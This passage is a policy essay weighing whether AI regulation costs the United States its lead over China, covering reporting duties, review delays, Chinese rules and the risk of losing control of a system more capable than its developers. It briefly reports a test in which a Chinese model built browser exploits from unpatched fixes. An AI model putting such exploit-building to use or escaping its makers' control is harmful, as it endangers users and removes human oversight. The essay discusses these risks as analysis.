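The reporting duty that Trump repealed in January 2025 did not make companies wait, but complying would have cost them money. If a company gave the work to five engineers and lawyers at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $2.5 million a year, or 2.5% of the cost of training a single $100 million model. These figures are guesses, but the real ones would have to be many times larger to affect a race. There is perhaps a 95% chance that keeping the duty would have shortened American developers' lead by less than a week.

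Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed companies up. Some of his examples don't show this. Britain's financial regulator cut authorisation time by 40% for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, but that is compared with its usual approval process, not with having no process. Investors in one survey said clear regulation would do most to help their market grow, but they were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system and let the regulator charge fees. Even this faster review would erase the American lead in AI by nearly every measure.

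He admits that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Google had such costs in mind when it told the White House in March 2025 that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". The race argument is most convincing as a warning that light rules might lead to heavier ones, which was the Action Plan's complaint about Biden's order. But a licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress, and its opponents could have fought it there without giving up the reports.

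A review before release is a harder case because it takes time. Suppose the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order were compulsory and always took the full 30 days, and that the company would otherwise have released the model immediately. The effect on the United States' lead would depend on what happened during those 30 days.

| What happens during the review | Lead of 93 days | Lead of seven months (213 days) |
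|---|---|---|
| Only the release waits | Falls to 63 days | Falls to 183 days |
| Only the release waits, and half the delay passes to Chinese developers who learn from American models | Falls to 78 days | Falls to 198 days |
| The company stops all its work, for four models a year | Gone in about 9 months | Gone in about 21 months |

If only the release waits, the company loses the 30 days once. Every later model also comes out 30 days late, so the lead stays at 63 days and does not keep shrinking. If Chinese developers depend partly on released American models, the delay holds them back too:

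days of lead lost = 30 × (1 − share of the delay that passes to the follower)

If the share is one half, the loss is 15 days. People who believe that distillation is the main reason for China's progress should choose a high share, and so should worry less about reviews.

The lead disappears only in the last case, because the company loses another 30 days with each model. No American rule has worked like that. Developers train the next model while they test the finished one, and they already run tests before a release, so part of a government review would overlap with that work. The company and the government also have access to the new model throughout the review. The country loses a month of sales and public use, but the armed forces and the researchers lose little or nothing.

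Losing a third of a three-month lead would still matter, and the loss grows quickly with the length of the review. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed reviews of up to 90 days. If companies had always waited that long, a 93-day lead in public releases would have shrunk to three days. His objection to that draft was stronger than his officials' objection to Biden's reports. Yet the longest interruption the government is known to have imposed on an American model came from export controls, not a safety law, when Fable 5 was taken off the market for 18 days.

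### What China requires of its own developers

China was already restraining its AI companies when David Sacks said that it would "obviously not" do so. In July 2023 the Chinese government issued interim measures for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). According to Abiri, officials had softened the draft by dropping a general requirement to get a licence in advance and an unrealistic duty to guarantee that answers were true. They kept compulsory security assessments, the filing of algorithms with the authorities, and a duty to respect "core socialist values".

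The assessments delayed products at first. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, longer than any delay in the United States. But eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading models passed within weeks. The measures apply only to products for the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally while it waits for approval.

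Scholars disagree about how heavily China's AI rules burden its companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped trace the history of the race argument, calls the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's approach is lenient enough to give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. They may be describing different stages, since compliance was slow and unfamiliar in 2023 but routine two years later. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

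Most of China's AI regulation controls content. Checking whether a chatbot criticises the Communist Party does not show whether it can help someone make a pathogen. For catastrophic risks, China has relied more on guidance. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies can ignore it without penalty. By December 2025, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had still not fulfilled the safety commitment it made in Seoul.

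The third premise is therefore false about regulation in general, but closer to the truth about rules against severe dangers. Sacks could fairly have said that China's rules were doing little to prevent a catastrophe, but not that they left Chinese companies free. Only the burden of regulation matters in a race, whatever its purpose, and in 2023 and 2024 that burden was probably heavier for Chinese developers than for American ones.

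### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

How much a lead matters also depends on China's aims. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as if they expect one breakthrough to decide everything. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom probably believe it.

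Others take China's ambitions more seriously. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human abilities. That recommendation is evidence of American fear more than of Chinese plans, for which Chinese statements are a better source. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the *People's Daily*.

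These statements show that China wants to be strong in AI, but not that it thinks the first country to reach some level of AI will dominate the world. Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download their best models, including Americans, which would be odd for a government to allow if it thought so. But a secret programme would leave few public traces, and the companies may publish their weights for commercial reasons that have little to do with state strategy.

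Policy may also be changing. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported, including some involving advanced models and computing clusters. This is a step towards the kind of control that Rendall and his co-authors had found missing. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and it does not limit what Chinese companies develop. China is probably not racing to superintelligence yet. If so, Rendall and his co-authors have good reason to fear that American talk of a race could prompt China to start racing.

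### Speed against protection

The last premise compares two kinds of danger. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing. First, the United States might lose the race. Second, a government that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might go to war, though they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that still looks harmless. Third, developers in a hurry might lose control of a system more capable than they are, because they had less time to make sure it pursued the goals they intended. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

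Some experts doubt that superintelligence would be so powerful. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against such a system. This doubt weakens the case for racing as much as the case for caution, because if no AI system can overcome a nuclear deterrent, a country can survive finishing second and gains less by finishing first. A system that could overcome one would also pose a serious risk of escaping human control. The argument for racing is strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to change the military balance but not powerful enough to escape its makers' control. Many people in Washington seem to expect something like that, and they may be right.

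Whether a particular rule is worth its cost then comes down to a comparison:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × harm of a catastrophe > rise in the chance of losing the lead × harm of losing it

If a compulsory 30-day review raised the chance of losing the lead at a decisive moment by one percentage point, and losing the lead were as bad as a catastrophe, the review would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one point to be worthwhile. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad as losing the lead, a cut of more than a tenth of a point would be enough. The one-point figure is invented, and someone who expects AI to transform warfare within a year or two might choose five. Biden's reporting requirement had almost no effect on the chance of losing the lead, so even a slight benefit would justify it. The benefit may have been slight, because officials had no power to act on what they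 learned.

Supporters of the race argument rightly stress that American rules do not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. No American reporting requirement could have prevented that. But Chinese models trail American ones by some months, so testing the best American model gives early warning of what anyone will later be able to download. A government that drops the test to protect its lead loses that warning.
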